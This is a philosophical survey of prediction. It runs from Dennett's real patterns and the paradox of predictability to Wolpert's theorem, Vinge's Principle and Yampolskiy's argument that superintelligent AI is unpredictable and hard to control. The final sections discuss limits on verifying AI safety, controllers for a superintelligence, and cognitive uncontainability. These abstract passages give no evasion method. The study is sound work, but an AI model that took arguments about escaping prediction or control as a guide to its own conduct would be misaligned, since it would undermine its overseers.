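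Dennett then imagines a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone. Her replies make it clear that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, which cannot see how anyone who knew nothing about the route could know that the man who got out at the shop would get back in.

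A member of Dennett's audience pointed out that the Martian could have calculated the human's prediction too, by tracking the particles in the human's body. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism with so little information had produced a true sentence.

Dennett admits a more serious flaw in the story. The Martian is competing with the human, so it must already think of the human as someone with beliefs who wants to win, and the story doesn't explain why it wouldn't see Mrs Gardner the same way. Disguising the human as a Martian could avoid the problem, but Dennett also concludes from it that beings who communicate and compete have to take the intentional stance towards themselves and one another, even if they can also predict each other's particles.

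### What makes a pattern real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains more precisely what the Martians might miss. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits, but if the picture consists of black and white stripes, a much shorter description will do. Dennett counts a pattern as real if the data have a description shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

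An imperfect pattern can still shorten the description. If 1% of the dots, scattered at random, are the wrong colour, the most efficient code takes about 73 bits on average to record the errors, plus a few more to describe the stripes. With 25% errors, it takes about 730 bits, which is still a saving. With 50% errors, the stripes are gone and there is no saving. The possible saving depends on the dots, even though an observer with different eyes might never notice the stripes.

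Dennett gives the example of a computer inside the Game of Life. A large enough arrangement of cells can carry out any computation, so one could play chess against itself. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. Someone could predict the computer's next move by calculating what happens to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by considering what a good chess player would do. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it is the only one a person could carry out in their head.

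### Are the patterns only shortcuts?

The main objection is that the patterns matter only because we are limited. An ideal simulator would not need shortcuts, so perhaps beliefs and chess moves are convenient fictions.

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, considers the same objection to fluids. A small box of water contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and describing their positions and velocities takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Fluid dynamics needs only a few smooth functions for quantities such as density and temperature. If this makes water a fiction, then atoms and the scientists who study them are fictions too, because they are also patterns in something more fundamental. Wallace accepts that calling a pattern real just because it is useful comes uncomfortably close to treating it as a fiction. But the equations for fluids approximately follow from those for atoms, given certain assumptions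 about the starting state, and this is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on what anyone finds useful.

An ideal simulator could discover such facts. It could vary the stockbroker's movements, run the world forward each time, and find that the market hardly changed. Dennett's argument shows that a list of correct predictions, one for each particle, leaves something out, but a being with complete knowledge could also know what the list omits, so it need not be ignorant of beliefs.

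In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) objects that nothing separates real patterns from bogus ones. Any set of data can be written as any pattern we like plus a remainder, so even random dots contain stripes if we allow enough exceptions. McAllister argues that neither compression nor predictive success can separate them, because how well a pattern compresses the data depends on what other causes are present, and any limit on how many errors a real pattern may have would be arbitrary. McAllister concludes that all patterns are real.

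Even if this view is right about which patterns have causes in the world, some patterns are more useful to a predictor than others. On McAllister's own account, a pattern can fit new data worse than it fitted the old, so someone who bet on the old fit would lose money. We don't need a general theory of reality to see this. Dennett similarly notes that astrologers have got rich by selling their patterns but never by betting on them.

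Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about which of two successful patterns gives a person's real beliefs. Two people might explain Ella's behaviour by different sets of beliefs and desires, and predict her equally well over the years while disagreeing about some important decisions. Each would treat their own mistakes as noise. An ideal simulator in a deterministic world could predict everything Ella would do, but this might not settle which account was correct.

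The post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* reads Dennett as saying that no observer-independent fact determines whether something is an agent, although how well the intentional stance works for a given observer is an objective fact. The first claim fits awkwardly with *True Believers*, where Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon". The second explains why the human in the contest did so well. The phone call was enough for the human to predict the visitors and the wine, and would have been just as useful if no Martian had calculated the car's route.

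## When the predictor is part of the world it predicts

An ideal simulator can predict Ruth partly because nothing it does affects her. If she learned its prediction before she acted, she could do the opposite.

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish *external predictability*, by an observer outside the universe, from *embedded predictability*, where a person, a computer or some other part of the universe could predict everything that happens in it. They argue that determinism guarantees only external predictability.

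To show this, they allow the embedded predictor perfect measurements and unlimited calculation, and then describe a single event that it still can't predict.

### The red and green lights

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines a box with a red light, a green light and an input for predictions. If someone enters "green", the box flashes red, and if they enter "red", it flashes green. This is a *counterpredictive device*, a system built to do the opposite of any prediction it receives about itself. It needs only simple wiring and works in a deterministic world.

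Suppose a predictor has to enter its prediction one minute before the box flashes. Let P be the prediction and A the colour that the box then flashes. The *paradox of predictability* follows in a few steps:

1. The predictor succeeds only if P = A.
2. The predictor reveals P to the box.
3. The box follows the rule that if it receives P, then A = not-P.
4. From steps 2 and 3, A = not-P.
5. Substituting this into step 1 gives P = not-P.

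No colour satisfies the last equation, so every prediction the predictor can enter will be wrong.

This doesn't mean that the colour is undetermined. Suppose the predictor always enters "green" when it can't find a correct answer. The box will then flash red, and an external observer can foresee both events. Rummens and Cuypers point out that the predictor can foresee them too. But it can't enter "red", because then the box would flash green.

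They explain the difference between the two observers by counting equations. If U₀ is the state of the universe at the start, the laws fix both the embedded prediction and the colour:

P = g(U₀)

A = h(U₀).

An external observer's prediction, P*, lies outside the universe that contains the predicted outcome, A. Requiring P* = A adds one equation and one new unknown, so a solution always exists. When the predictor is part of the universe, the laws already fix both its prediction, P, and the outcome. Requiring P = A then adds an equation but no unknown, so nothing guarantees that the two values match.

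A prediction can usually match the outcome when predicting has little effect on the target. The gravity of an astronomer's computer pulls on Jupiter, but too weakly to make a practical difference to the forecast of Jupiter's position.

### Public predictions that come true

When the action depends on the prediction through some rule f, the predictor needs a prediction that satisfies P = f(P). For a box with two lights, there are four possible rules:

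| The box's rule | Flashes if told "red" | Flashes if told "green" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flash red | red | red | "red" |
| Always flash green | green | green | "green" |
| Do as predicted | red | green | either |
| Do the opposite | green | red | none |

Only one of these four rules makes every prediction wrong, so Rummens and Cuypers seem too pessimistic when they say that equations of this kind will generally have no solution. With n possible outcomes, a rule picked at random makes every prediction wrong with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 25% for two outcomes and stays below 37% for any n.

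Published election forecasts can be correct even though they affect how people vote. Suppose a candidate will get 60% of the vote minus a fifth of whatever share a pollster publishes, because a high forecast makes supporters stay at home. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 48%, but a published forecast of 50% turns out to be correct. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a correct forecast exists whenever the vote changes continuously with the published figure. His result doesn't apply to the light box because its light can only be red or green.

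A predictor may also be able to truthfully announce one fact but not another. *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, a forum post, describes a gambler and an oracle who knows that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. If the oracle tells the gambler "you will win your next bet", the gambler bets on the Red Sox and loses. If it says "you will lose", the gambler bets on the Yankees and wins. The oracle can't truthfully announce the result of the bet, but it can announce the result of the game because that doesn't depend on what the gambler hears.

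### Why a faster predictor still fails

If the predictor can change its prediction faster than the box can respond, it might make a final prediction that the box has no time to contradict. It works out that the box will respond to "green" by flashing red, so it changes its prediction to "red". It then works out that the box will respond to "red" by flashing green, so it changes back, and so on.

Rummens and Cuypers accept that this works if there is no limit on how late the predictor may answer. Suppose the box takes a tenth of a second to respond. A predictor that enters its answer a twentieth of a second before the flash can be right, but only because the colour is already fixed. We can make the lead time of such a forecast as short as we like by choosing a faster box.

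The predictor must announce its answer to a box that does the opposite of whatever is predicted, and must do so at a fixed time that leaves the box long enough to respond. A faster computer will only find out sooner that no answer works. Complete knowledge of the box's wiring doesn't help either, because the predictor still has to solve P = not-P, which has no solution.

### The debate from Popper to Lewis

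Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor can fully predict its own future, even in classical physics. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of his arguments are that a machine can't describe its own activity of describing and that it can't contain enough information about itself. In another argument, which uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Popper asked whether a computer could predict if it would later be able to answer a particular mathematical question about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that answers any question about mathematics with an error message, which the computer could easily predict.

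According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper concluded that the universe is not deterministic in the scientific sense, which for both Popper and Takács includes predictability from within. The conclusion doesn't follow if determinism means only that the past and the laws fix the future, since the colour of the light can be fixed even if nobody can enter it correctly.

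From 1960 Donald MacKay applied a similar argument to people. He imagined a brain that works as mechanically as a clock, and scientists who can calculate what its owner will do. If they tell the owner their prediction, they change the brain they based it on. MacKay inferred that a free choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. But Rummens and Cuypers object that he counted a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person heard it and believed it. This is an odd requirement, because "Ruth will order soup" can be true even if she would have ordered something else after hearing it.

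In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a version in which the predictor doesn't reveal the prediction. The person choosing has the same information and abilities as the predictor, so they work out the prediction themselves and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or none at all, and called this an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven confused what the information implies with what the predictor can work out. In a deterministic world, complete information does imply the choice, and an external observer could derive it.

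David Lewis and J. S. Richardson made a different objection in 1966. Scriven had assumed that the predictor and the chooser both have enough time to finish their calculations. For any chooser there may be a predictor who is fast enough, and vice versa, but it doesn't follow that both can finish in the same contest. Suppose each must simulate the other's entire calculation, step by step, and then take at least one more step. Each calculation would then have to be longer than the other, which is impossible.

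This is a good reply to Scriven, but it doesn't help with the light box. The box doesn't have to simulate anyone, because the predictor gives it the prediction.

### Does the predictor lack information?

More recent philosophers have tried to explain why an embedded predictor fails. Ismael argues that determinism does not guarantee such a predictor the information it would need.

In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, is enough to determine what happens next, because an object not on the list could exert a force that changes the result. Someone who wants to be certain must also know that the list is complete, and Ismael argues that nobody inside the universe can learn this by collecting facts one at a time.

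Relativity makes the problem clearer, because nothing travels faster than light. Light from the Sun takes a little over eight minutes to reach the Earth. Suppose the light from a solar flare arrives half a minute after the predictor has entered its prediction and half a minute before the box flashes. The flare could affect the box, but the predictor could not have known about it. Ismael adds that the predictor is not merely ignorant of a past event, because in relativity observers moving at different speeds disagree about whether the flare came before the prediction, and none of them is more correct than the others.

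Ismael therefore treats complete information about the universe as equivalent to information from the future, and compares the paradox to time travel. The philosopher John Earman imagined a rocket that can send a probe into its own past. The rocket fires the probe unless a sensor has detected the probe arriving. If it fires, the probe arrives in the past and stops it from firing, and if it doesn't fire, no probe arrives to stop it, so it fires. A predictor that knew the whole state of the universe would create a similar loop by passing information about the flash to a box that can prevent it.

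Missing information can explain why the predictor might be wrong about the box, but not why it must be wrong. The predictor lacks the same information about an ordinary lamp on a timer, yet it can predict the lamp almost perfectly. The box is different only because the predictor has to tell it the prediction.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, raises the related objection that a predictor who can't *know* the complete state of the universe might still guess it correctly. Suppose it has collected many facts and hopes that there are no others. If it is right, and calculates correctly, it has everything it needs to work out the colour, yet it will still fail if it enters the result. Dorst also describes a universe like the Game of Life with a clearly labelled edge, where an inhabitant could apparently visit every cell and learn the whole state.

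Ismael gives a second explanation, which seems sufficient on its own. Any calculation of the colour has to include the prediction, because the prediction is one of the causes of the flash. Rummens and Cuypers give essentially the same explanation, and it also applies to lucky guessers.

### Are the laws still unfinished?

Dorst prefers an explanation that Ismael gave in the book chapter *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016) and later gave up. It relies on the Humean view, named after the philosopher David Hume, that the laws of nature are the best summary of everything that ever happens and don't make things happen. The laws therefore depend on the whole of history, much as a melody depends on all of its notes. A listener may recognise a melody from its first four notes, but a different ending would make it a different melody.

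On this view, the laws summarise a history that includes the box's flash. If a predictor uses its theory of the laws to calculate one colour and the box flashes the other, the correct summary has to include that result. So if the predictor had the right starting state and calculated correctly, its theory must be wrong.

Dorst thinks that people who reject the Humean view have no comparable explanation. Suppose God has written on a stone tablet everything that will ever happen. Someone reads on the tablet which colour the box will flash, and enters that colour. If the box works, they must have misread the tablet, however carefully they looked. Dorst finds it mysterious that a future event could guarantee a mistake now.

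Dorst admits that the Humean explanation works only if there are not yet any facts about the future, because otherwise the complete summary would already be settled when the predictor made its guess. That view of time appears to conflict with relativity, which doesn't divide events into past and future in the same way for everyone.

It also seems unnecessary, as another of Dorst's examples shows. Avi has guessed the complete state of the universe at some time in the past. A jealous colleague, Trey, plans to build a counterpredictive device, calculate from Avi's guess what it will do, and enter the result into the device. If Trey carries out the plan correctly, Avi's guess must be wrong. Avi should therefore become less confident on hearing about the plan, and even has a reason to placate Trey. Yet it is unclear how Trey's plans could be evidence about the distant past.

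Trey's plans can be relevant to Avi's guess without any influence from the future, because Avi and Trey have a common past. Suppose the laws are known, and call the true past state s. In a deterministic world, s leads both to Avi's guess and to whatever Trey does. If s leads Avi to guess correctly, it can't also lead Trey to calculate correctly from that guess and enter the result in a working box. It must instead lead to Trey losing interest, making an error or building a faulty device. Avi can therefore learn something about s from news about Trey, though the news doesn't change s. This shows how Trey's plans can be relevant, although Dorst might say that it merely restates the impossibility.

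### The comparison with the halting problem

A counterpredictive device resembles the program D in the proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, since D does the opposite of what the supposed halting algorithm, H, predicts. In 2021 the philosopher Victor Gijsbers argued that this resemblance explains the paradox. As Takács summarises the argument, what matters is whether something in the universe can run the predictor's procedure, not whether the predictor itself is inside the universe. A system that can run the procedure could find out what it predicts and do the opposite, so even an external observer who used the same procedure would fail.

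This is right about a fixed procedure, but the box has a deadline. An external observer who can simulate every step up to the deadline will learn the colour. The box can't defeat this observer by completing the same simulation first, because that simulation includes everything the box does.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that the halting problem concerns programs that might run forever, whereas the paradox concerns what happens at a known time. The light box also doesn't need to contain the predictor's procedure, and anyone who knows what the predictor will enter can easily work out what the box will do. Both proofs use a system that does the opposite of what is predicted, but the light box proof is simpler and doesn't need Turing's theorem.

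### Does anything need explaining?

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that we can resolve the paradox without denying that an embedded predictor could know everything. They compare the paradox to the case of someone who claims to have correctly predicted that you will eat eggs tomorrow, and adds that you will decide against eggs because of the prediction. The claim contradicts itself whatever the speaker knows, even if the speaker received the information from the future instead of calculating it.

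Syrakos reaches a similar conclusion with a row of dominoes. A player has to predict whether the last domino will fall, and indicates the prediction by putting a heavy block into one of two slots beside it. To indicate "it will fall," the player must put the block in the near slot, where it holds the domino up. To indicate "it will stand," the player must put the block in the far slot, where it lets the domino fall.

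The player must either hold the domino up and have it fall, or let it fall and have it stand. Nobody would expect more knowledge of physics to help with this, but the word "predict" makes the task sound like a test of knowledge. In another of Syrakos's examples, someone must fill in a square on a sheet of paper to indicate that the square will be empty.

Dorst replies that even a logical impossibility can be worth explaining. Mathematicians who have proved that a theorem is true often look for another proof that shows why. This is reasonable, but the dominoes already provide an explanation. The player fails because their way of stating the prediction causes the opposite result. We don't need a hidden limit on the player's knowledge or an unusual theory of laws to explain this.

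Rummens and Cuypers are still right that determinism doesn't guarantee predictability for a predictor that is part of the world it predicts. This is less surprising than it first appears, because the predictor must both work out what the box will do and enter that prediction where the prediction changes what the box does.

### Predicting oneself

People who predict their own decisions can't easily separate predicting from deciding. In a review of Syrakos's paper, Ehtibar Dzhafarov imagines an all-knowing demon trying to predict whether it will move in an hour. The demon knows that it can act against any prediction it makes, and ends up in "predictive paralysis". Dzhafarov compares this part of the problem to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false").

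Takács argues that self-prediction is the real source of the paradox and is always impossible. Suppose Peter has a computer that stores the laws L and the complete state of his brain, S. It calculates that L and S imply a decision P and shows him the result. Reading the result changes his brain from S to S′, so the original calculation no longer applies. He would need a new prediction based on S′, and reading that would change his brain again.

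This argument shows only that the prediction might fail. Many people, for example, correctly predict what they will have for breakfast. Similarly, if the computer tells Peter that he will order coffee, hearing this changes his brain, but he may still want coffee. A new prediction that took the change into account would then be the same as the old one.

Peter would find it much harder to learn the exact future state of his own brain. The prediction would have to describe his brain after he had read it, including his memory of the prediction. A complete description would also have to fit inside his brain along with everything else there. These obstacles don't rule out predicting which drink he will choose, so whether self-prediction is possible depends on what he is trying to predict.

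Sometimes self-prediction is easy because the prediction makes itself true. Ismael imagines asking an oracle, "Is the answer you are about to give 'no'?" Neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. But if someone asks the oracle what its next answer will be, any answer is correct. Ismael thinks decisions work the same way. When Ruth decides to go for a walk, she doesn't need evidence of what she will decide. Her decision also gives her good evidence about what she will do next, though not certainty, since she may fall asleep on the sofa. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked how "I'm going to go for a walk" differs from "I'm going to be sick". On Ismael's account, they differ because the walk depends on Ruth's decision, and she can make her prediction of that decision true by deciding.

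The physicist Seth Lloyd has proposed that we feel free because, in general, we can't find out what we will decide by any method quicker than deciding. Ismael thinks this overemphasizes computing. Even if someone had a quicker method, they could look at its result and then do something else.

### Sealed predictions

Aaronson points out that a predictor can avoid the paradox by keeping its prediction secret until after the event, for example by encrypting it or sealing it in an envelope. People could therefore be predictable even if they could always do the opposite of a prediction they were told.

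The light box needs a rule for what to do when it receives no prediction. If that rule is to flash red, the predictor can write "red", seal the envelope and be right. In Takács's example, a predictor posts a letter forecasting how Jacob will vote. Jacob reads it after the election and finds it correct.

The predictor can also prove that it didn't change its answer later. It joins the prediction to a long random number, puts both through a scrambling function such as SHA-256, and publishes the output. After Ruth acts, it reveals the prediction and the number so that anyone can repeat the calculation. Without the random number, Ruth could scramble the words "accept" and "refuse" herself and see which one matched the published output. An opponent with unlimited computing power could try every possible number, so the envelope would be safer against such an opponent.

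Sealing the prediction in an envelope doesn't help in Scriven's version, because the chooser can work out the prediction without opening it. The result then depends on who has enough information and time to finish their calculations, as Lewis and Richardson said. Acting on a forecast can also reveal it. If Ruth's employer offers her exactly the lowest salary that the prediction machine forecasts she would accept, she may be able to infer the forecast from the offer.

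Complete secrecy is physically impossible. Rummens and Cuypers note that gravity and electromagnetic forces have unlimited range, so a predictor always has some effect on what it predicts. Popper said that perfect isolation would require a "one-way membrane" that let information reach the predictor but let nothing out. Ordinary predictions don't need perfect isolation, because Jacob can't work out what a letter says from its gravitational pull.

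### What the paradox shows about people

The light box is as unpredictable as Ruth in the sense that matters to the paradox, though it has no thoughts or wishes. Syrakos gives the example of a computer program that asks the user to predict its choice and then prints the opposite. Anyone can read and understand the whole program. So if the ability to defy predictions shows that someone has free will, the program has free will too.

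The paradox shows that people can believe, without contradiction, that determinism is true and that they can reject predictions about themselves. Rummens and Cuypers call this ability "take-it-or-leave-it control". Unlike the box, which has to reject every prediction, a person can accept some. Ruth might go along with a forecast that she will help her neighbour, but rebel if she discovers that the forecaster is trying to manipulate her. She might also learn that a prediction rests on a biological urge and decide not to act on that urge. Deterministic processes in her brain could produce all of these responses.

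But people defy predictions less reliably than the box does. Ismael (2016) asks whether anything could stop someone whose policy is to act against every prediction, and suggests that most of us would answer no. The answer depends on the prediction. If a doctor tells Ruth that she will fall asleep within the next five days, she may be determined to prove the doctor wrong and still fall asleep. How many predictions she can defy depends on her brain and body, so we can't work it out from the logic of the paradox.

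### Wolpert's theorem

In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert published a more general result about predictors that belong to the world they predict. It holds even if the predictor reveals nothing, and it covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

Let U be the set of all possible histories of a world. An *inference device* consists of two functions of a history u in U. The *setup*, X(u), describes how someone has prepared the device, including the question they asked it. The *conclusion*, Y(u), is its answer, 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Each answer occurs in at least one history.

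Let Z(u) be a fact about the world that also takes the value 1 or −1, such as whether Ruth accepts a job. The device can *infer* Z if it can answer both "Is Z equal to 1?" and "Is Z equal to −1?" This means that each question has a setup x for which the device answers correctly in every history where X(u) = x.

Wolpert proved that for every inference device there is some fact that it can't infer. The proof takes Z to be the device's own conclusion, Y. The correct answer to "Is Y equal to −1?" is "yes" when Y is −1 and "no" when Y is 1, so in numbers the correct answer is always −Y. To answer this question reliably, the device would need a setup that guarantees

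Y = −Y.

This is impossible because Y is either 1 or −1. Ismael asks the oracle the same question when she asks whether its next answer will be "no".

A further theorem shows that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Call their conclusions Y₁ and Y₂. If each device could infer the other, the first would have a setup that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂, and the second would have a setup that guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁. Some history would contain both setups, and in that history Y₁ would equal −Y₁, which is impossible.

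These proofs assume nothing about determinism, chaos or the speed of computers. They assume that the setup and the conclusion are both part of the history in question, which excludes an external observer, and that the device always answers "yes" or "no". A device that could withhold its answer would avoid being wrong, but would still not have answered the question. The theorem about two devices also assumes that their setups can occur in any combination. It could fail if something had linked the devices in advance so that the troublesome pair of setups never occurred.

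The first theorem shows only that a device can't answer every question about its own answers. It doesn't show that the device would be wrong about Ruth's job, next week's weather, or the light box when its prediction stays in an envelope. A different device may be able to infer the conclusion that the first one can't. For example, someone standing beside the oracle can wait for its answer to Ismael's question and correctly report whether it was "no".

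## Predicting an agent more capable than the predictor

Wolpert's theorem about two devices applies even when neither is more capable than the other. A different argument applies when the predictor is less capable than the agent it is predicting. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose Ruth could predict Deep Blue's move in every position. She could then play as well as Deep Blue by making whatever move she predicted it would make in her place. Ruth plays much worse than Deep Blue, so she can't predict all of its moves.

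*Vinge's Principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is the claim that an agent cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do. An editor once rejected one of Vinge's stories about a greater-than-human mind, saying that nobody could write it.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, restricts the claim to activities too complicated for perfect play. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a superintelligence could only draw against someone who does. Ruth might still fail to predict the superintelligence's moves, because all nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides play well.

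The entry also says the predictor must work "without machine aid". A reader objected that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion for a move that took three minutes. At one minute per position, Ruth would need about 68,000 years to predict that move. The reader concluded that the principle holds for Deep Blue only if the predictor has a time limit.

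### How much the chess argument rules out

Copying Deep Blue helps Ruth only if she can predict its moves in the positions that come up in her own games. Someone can memorise every move Deep Blue made in one game and still play badly.

The argument also does not hold in reverse. A player as good as Deep Blue might be unable to predict its moves, since many positions have several equally good ones. Similarly, Stockfish predicts people's moves less accurately than Maia, a weaker engine.

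Ruth doesn't have to be wrong very often, either. Suppose Deep Blue beats a certain opponent in 99% of games, while Ruth at her best wins 50%. If she copied her predictions of Deep Blue through a 40-move game, she would do as well as Deep Blue unless at least one prediction was wrong. If each prediction has an independent chance e of being wrong, she would win at least

0.99 − (1 − (1 − e)^40)

of her games. This can't be more than 0.50, so e must be at least about 1.7%. The difference in skill is therefore compatible with Ruth predicting 98% of Deep Blue's moves.

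### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose Deep Blue is about to make the first move of a chess game. It has 20 legal moves, and Ruth gives each a probability of 5%. This forecast is calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves will happen. Even if Ruth can't predict any of the moves, she may be able to predict who will win.

Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary machine that chooses its moves at random, using whatever probabilities Ruth would give for Deep Blue's moves. If Ruth is a reasonable player, her forecasts look like this:

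| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each legal first move | 5% | 5% |
| Penalty for her forecast of that move | 4.3 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Probability that the machine beats her | almost 100% | almost 0% |

An observer can predict the outcome a more capable agent will reach without being able to predict its individual actions. Suppose Ruth is taking a taxi to the airport in a city she doesn't know, and the route has ten junctions where the driver must turn left or right. At each junction she gives left and right a probability of 1/2 each, as she would if the driver were tossing a coin. If only one route leads to the airport, a driver who tossed a coin would have one chance in 1,024 of getting there, but a competent driver will almost certainly arrive. Ruth expects the competent driver to make every correct turn, even though she doesn't know which turns are correct.

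Ruth lacks a map in the taxi, but in chess she can see the whole board and knows the rules. There she lacks the computing power to work out which moves are good. An ideal simulator could predict the winner by predicting each of Deep Blue's moves, whereas Ruth has to rely on what she knows about Deep Blue's aim and skill.

A stronger player in Ruth's place would give sensible moves higher probabilities, so RandomBlue would play them more often. But if she still assigns a total probability of 20% each turn to moves that look like blunders, RandomBlue's chance of avoiding them all for 40 turns is 0.8^40, or about 1 in 7,500. She can expect to win sooner when RandomBlue plays one of these moves, but when Deep Blue does, she should suspect that it has found something she missed.

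A system doesn't need much intelligence to reach a predictable result by unpredictable steps. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict tomorrow's room temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people visit.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a general proof about superintelligence. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take to achieve its goals, even if we know those goals. The proof works by contradiction:

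1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. The person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

If the supposition in step 1 is that a person can predict *every* decision, the proof shows only that people will predict some decisions wrongly. Many others could be easy to predict. If someone asks a superintelligence whether 7 is prime and it is trying to answer truthfully, it will say yes. If it is playing chess and has only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can predict that move.

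Step 3 is the weakest, because a predictor can match an agent's decisions without being as smart as the agent. Suppose a superintelligence publishes its plans for the week every Monday and always keeps to them. Ruth can predict what it will do, and could make the same decisions herself, just by reading the plans. Being able to predict only its chess moves would also leave her far from matching its general intelligence, since it wouldn't help her design a drug.

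A person with a copy of the superintelligence's program and data and a fast enough computer could also predict its decisions by running the copy first, as Alice did with Bob. AI models are computer files, so a developer can already predict them this way if the copy receives the same input and random numbers.

The person and the computer together may be as smart as the superintelligence, but that doesn't contradict the definition, which requires only that a superintelligence be smarter than any *person*. In practice, though, running the copy is a poor way to find out whether the original would be dangerous, because the copy is a second superintelligence.

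The proof still supports a narrower claim. If a superintelligence outperforms Ruth at some activity, then Ruth, working unaided, can't correctly predict everything it would do in her place in time to act on her predictions. This version of Vinge's Principle specifies the predictor and the conditions.

Yampolskiy qualifies the result too. He notes that people may still be able to predict a superintelligence's actions better than chance, and that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, but that we can make it safer because we can predict some things about it. The proof of unpredictability isn't enough to show that AI can never be 100% safe. Deep Blue's developers couldn't predict its exact moves, but they knew it was harmless because all it could do was choose chess moves.

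Yampolskiy repeated the proof unchanged in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) is more cautious. Its table of theorems lists the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proved, but not rigorously, with the note "definition of superhuman?"

### Two arguments from computation

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. A program could run a second program and then harm people if the second one stops. Deciding whether the first program is safe would require deciding whether the second one stops.

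In an essay on what they call the prediction problem, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning applies to calculators. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will always behave like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. Similarly, an algorithm might be able to check one particular AI system, or a large class of them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think developers have to show that their own system belongs to such a class.

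They offer a different argument, meant to apply to any single, highly intelligent system. Suppose a simple algorithm could predict with certainty whether the system's decisions would be safe. The system could run this algorithm on itself and learn how it would decide before thinking the matter through. But they say no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its deliberation in advance, because the result depends on weighing the reasons. They conclude that no such algorithm exists.

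Deliberation may sometimes be cut short in this way. Someone about to divide 123,456,789 by 9 can first add up the number's digits. They come to 45, a multiple of 9, so the division will leave no remainder. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that adding the digits is part of the deliberation. But then running the safety algorithm could be part of it too, and the system would not be predicting its deliberation in advance.

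They also accept that their argument doesn't rule out predictions with high probability, which people often make about their own choices, but they doubt that such predictions will be good enough for safety. One reason is the good regulator theorem, which they read as saying that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as that system. A controller for a superintelligence might then be as complicated and as hard to predict as the superintelligence itself.

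Brcic and Yampolskiy describe a more limited theorem, which covers only the simplest optimal controllers. A controller can be good enough without being optimal. For example, a thermostat keeps a room close to 20°C without containing a model of the people who walk in and out.

### Unpredictable without being smarter

A coin toss is unpredictable but not smart, so failing to predict something is no evidence that it is smart. The LessWrong post *more on predicting agents* suggests thinking of relative intelligence as one agent's ability to predict another. Its example is an agent whose actions follow a polynomial, such as n². After seeing 1, 4 and 9, a predictor that can use only straight lines might add the last difference, 5, again and predict 14. A predictor that can also use squares will correctly predict 16.

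A commenter objected that by this definition nothing would be smarter than a true random number generator. The commenter also imagined that Alice favours teamwork and Bob favours working alone. Each can predict what the other will do but prefers their own strategy, and one of the strategies works better. This example shows a gap in the chess argument. If Ruth could predict Deep Blue, she would be able to play as well as it does, but she might trust her own moves more and lose.

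Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes another way a less capable agent can be unpredictable. An AI system might surprise people by searching through options they rarely consider, even if its results are worse than theirs. The entry suggests most stories about AI programs doing surprising things can be understood this way.

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if we can't effectively imagine or search through the options open to it. In the strong form, it also knows facts that we don't, so we wouldn't recognise its solution as a good one even if we saw it beforehand. An 11th-century builder who wanted to cool a house might understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work.

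Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* argues that superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability, because of Vinge's Principle. Such performance does imply that the agent will sometimes find better actions than we would have thought of, but it doesn't determine how often. A player might be able to predict 98% of the moves of a machine that nearly always beats her.

### Is the future after superintelligence unknowable?

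Vinge made a much broader claim in 1993. He wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate technology past the creation of superhuman intelligence felt "an opaque wall across the future". The claim covers predictions of the whole future of the world by everyone alive before that point.

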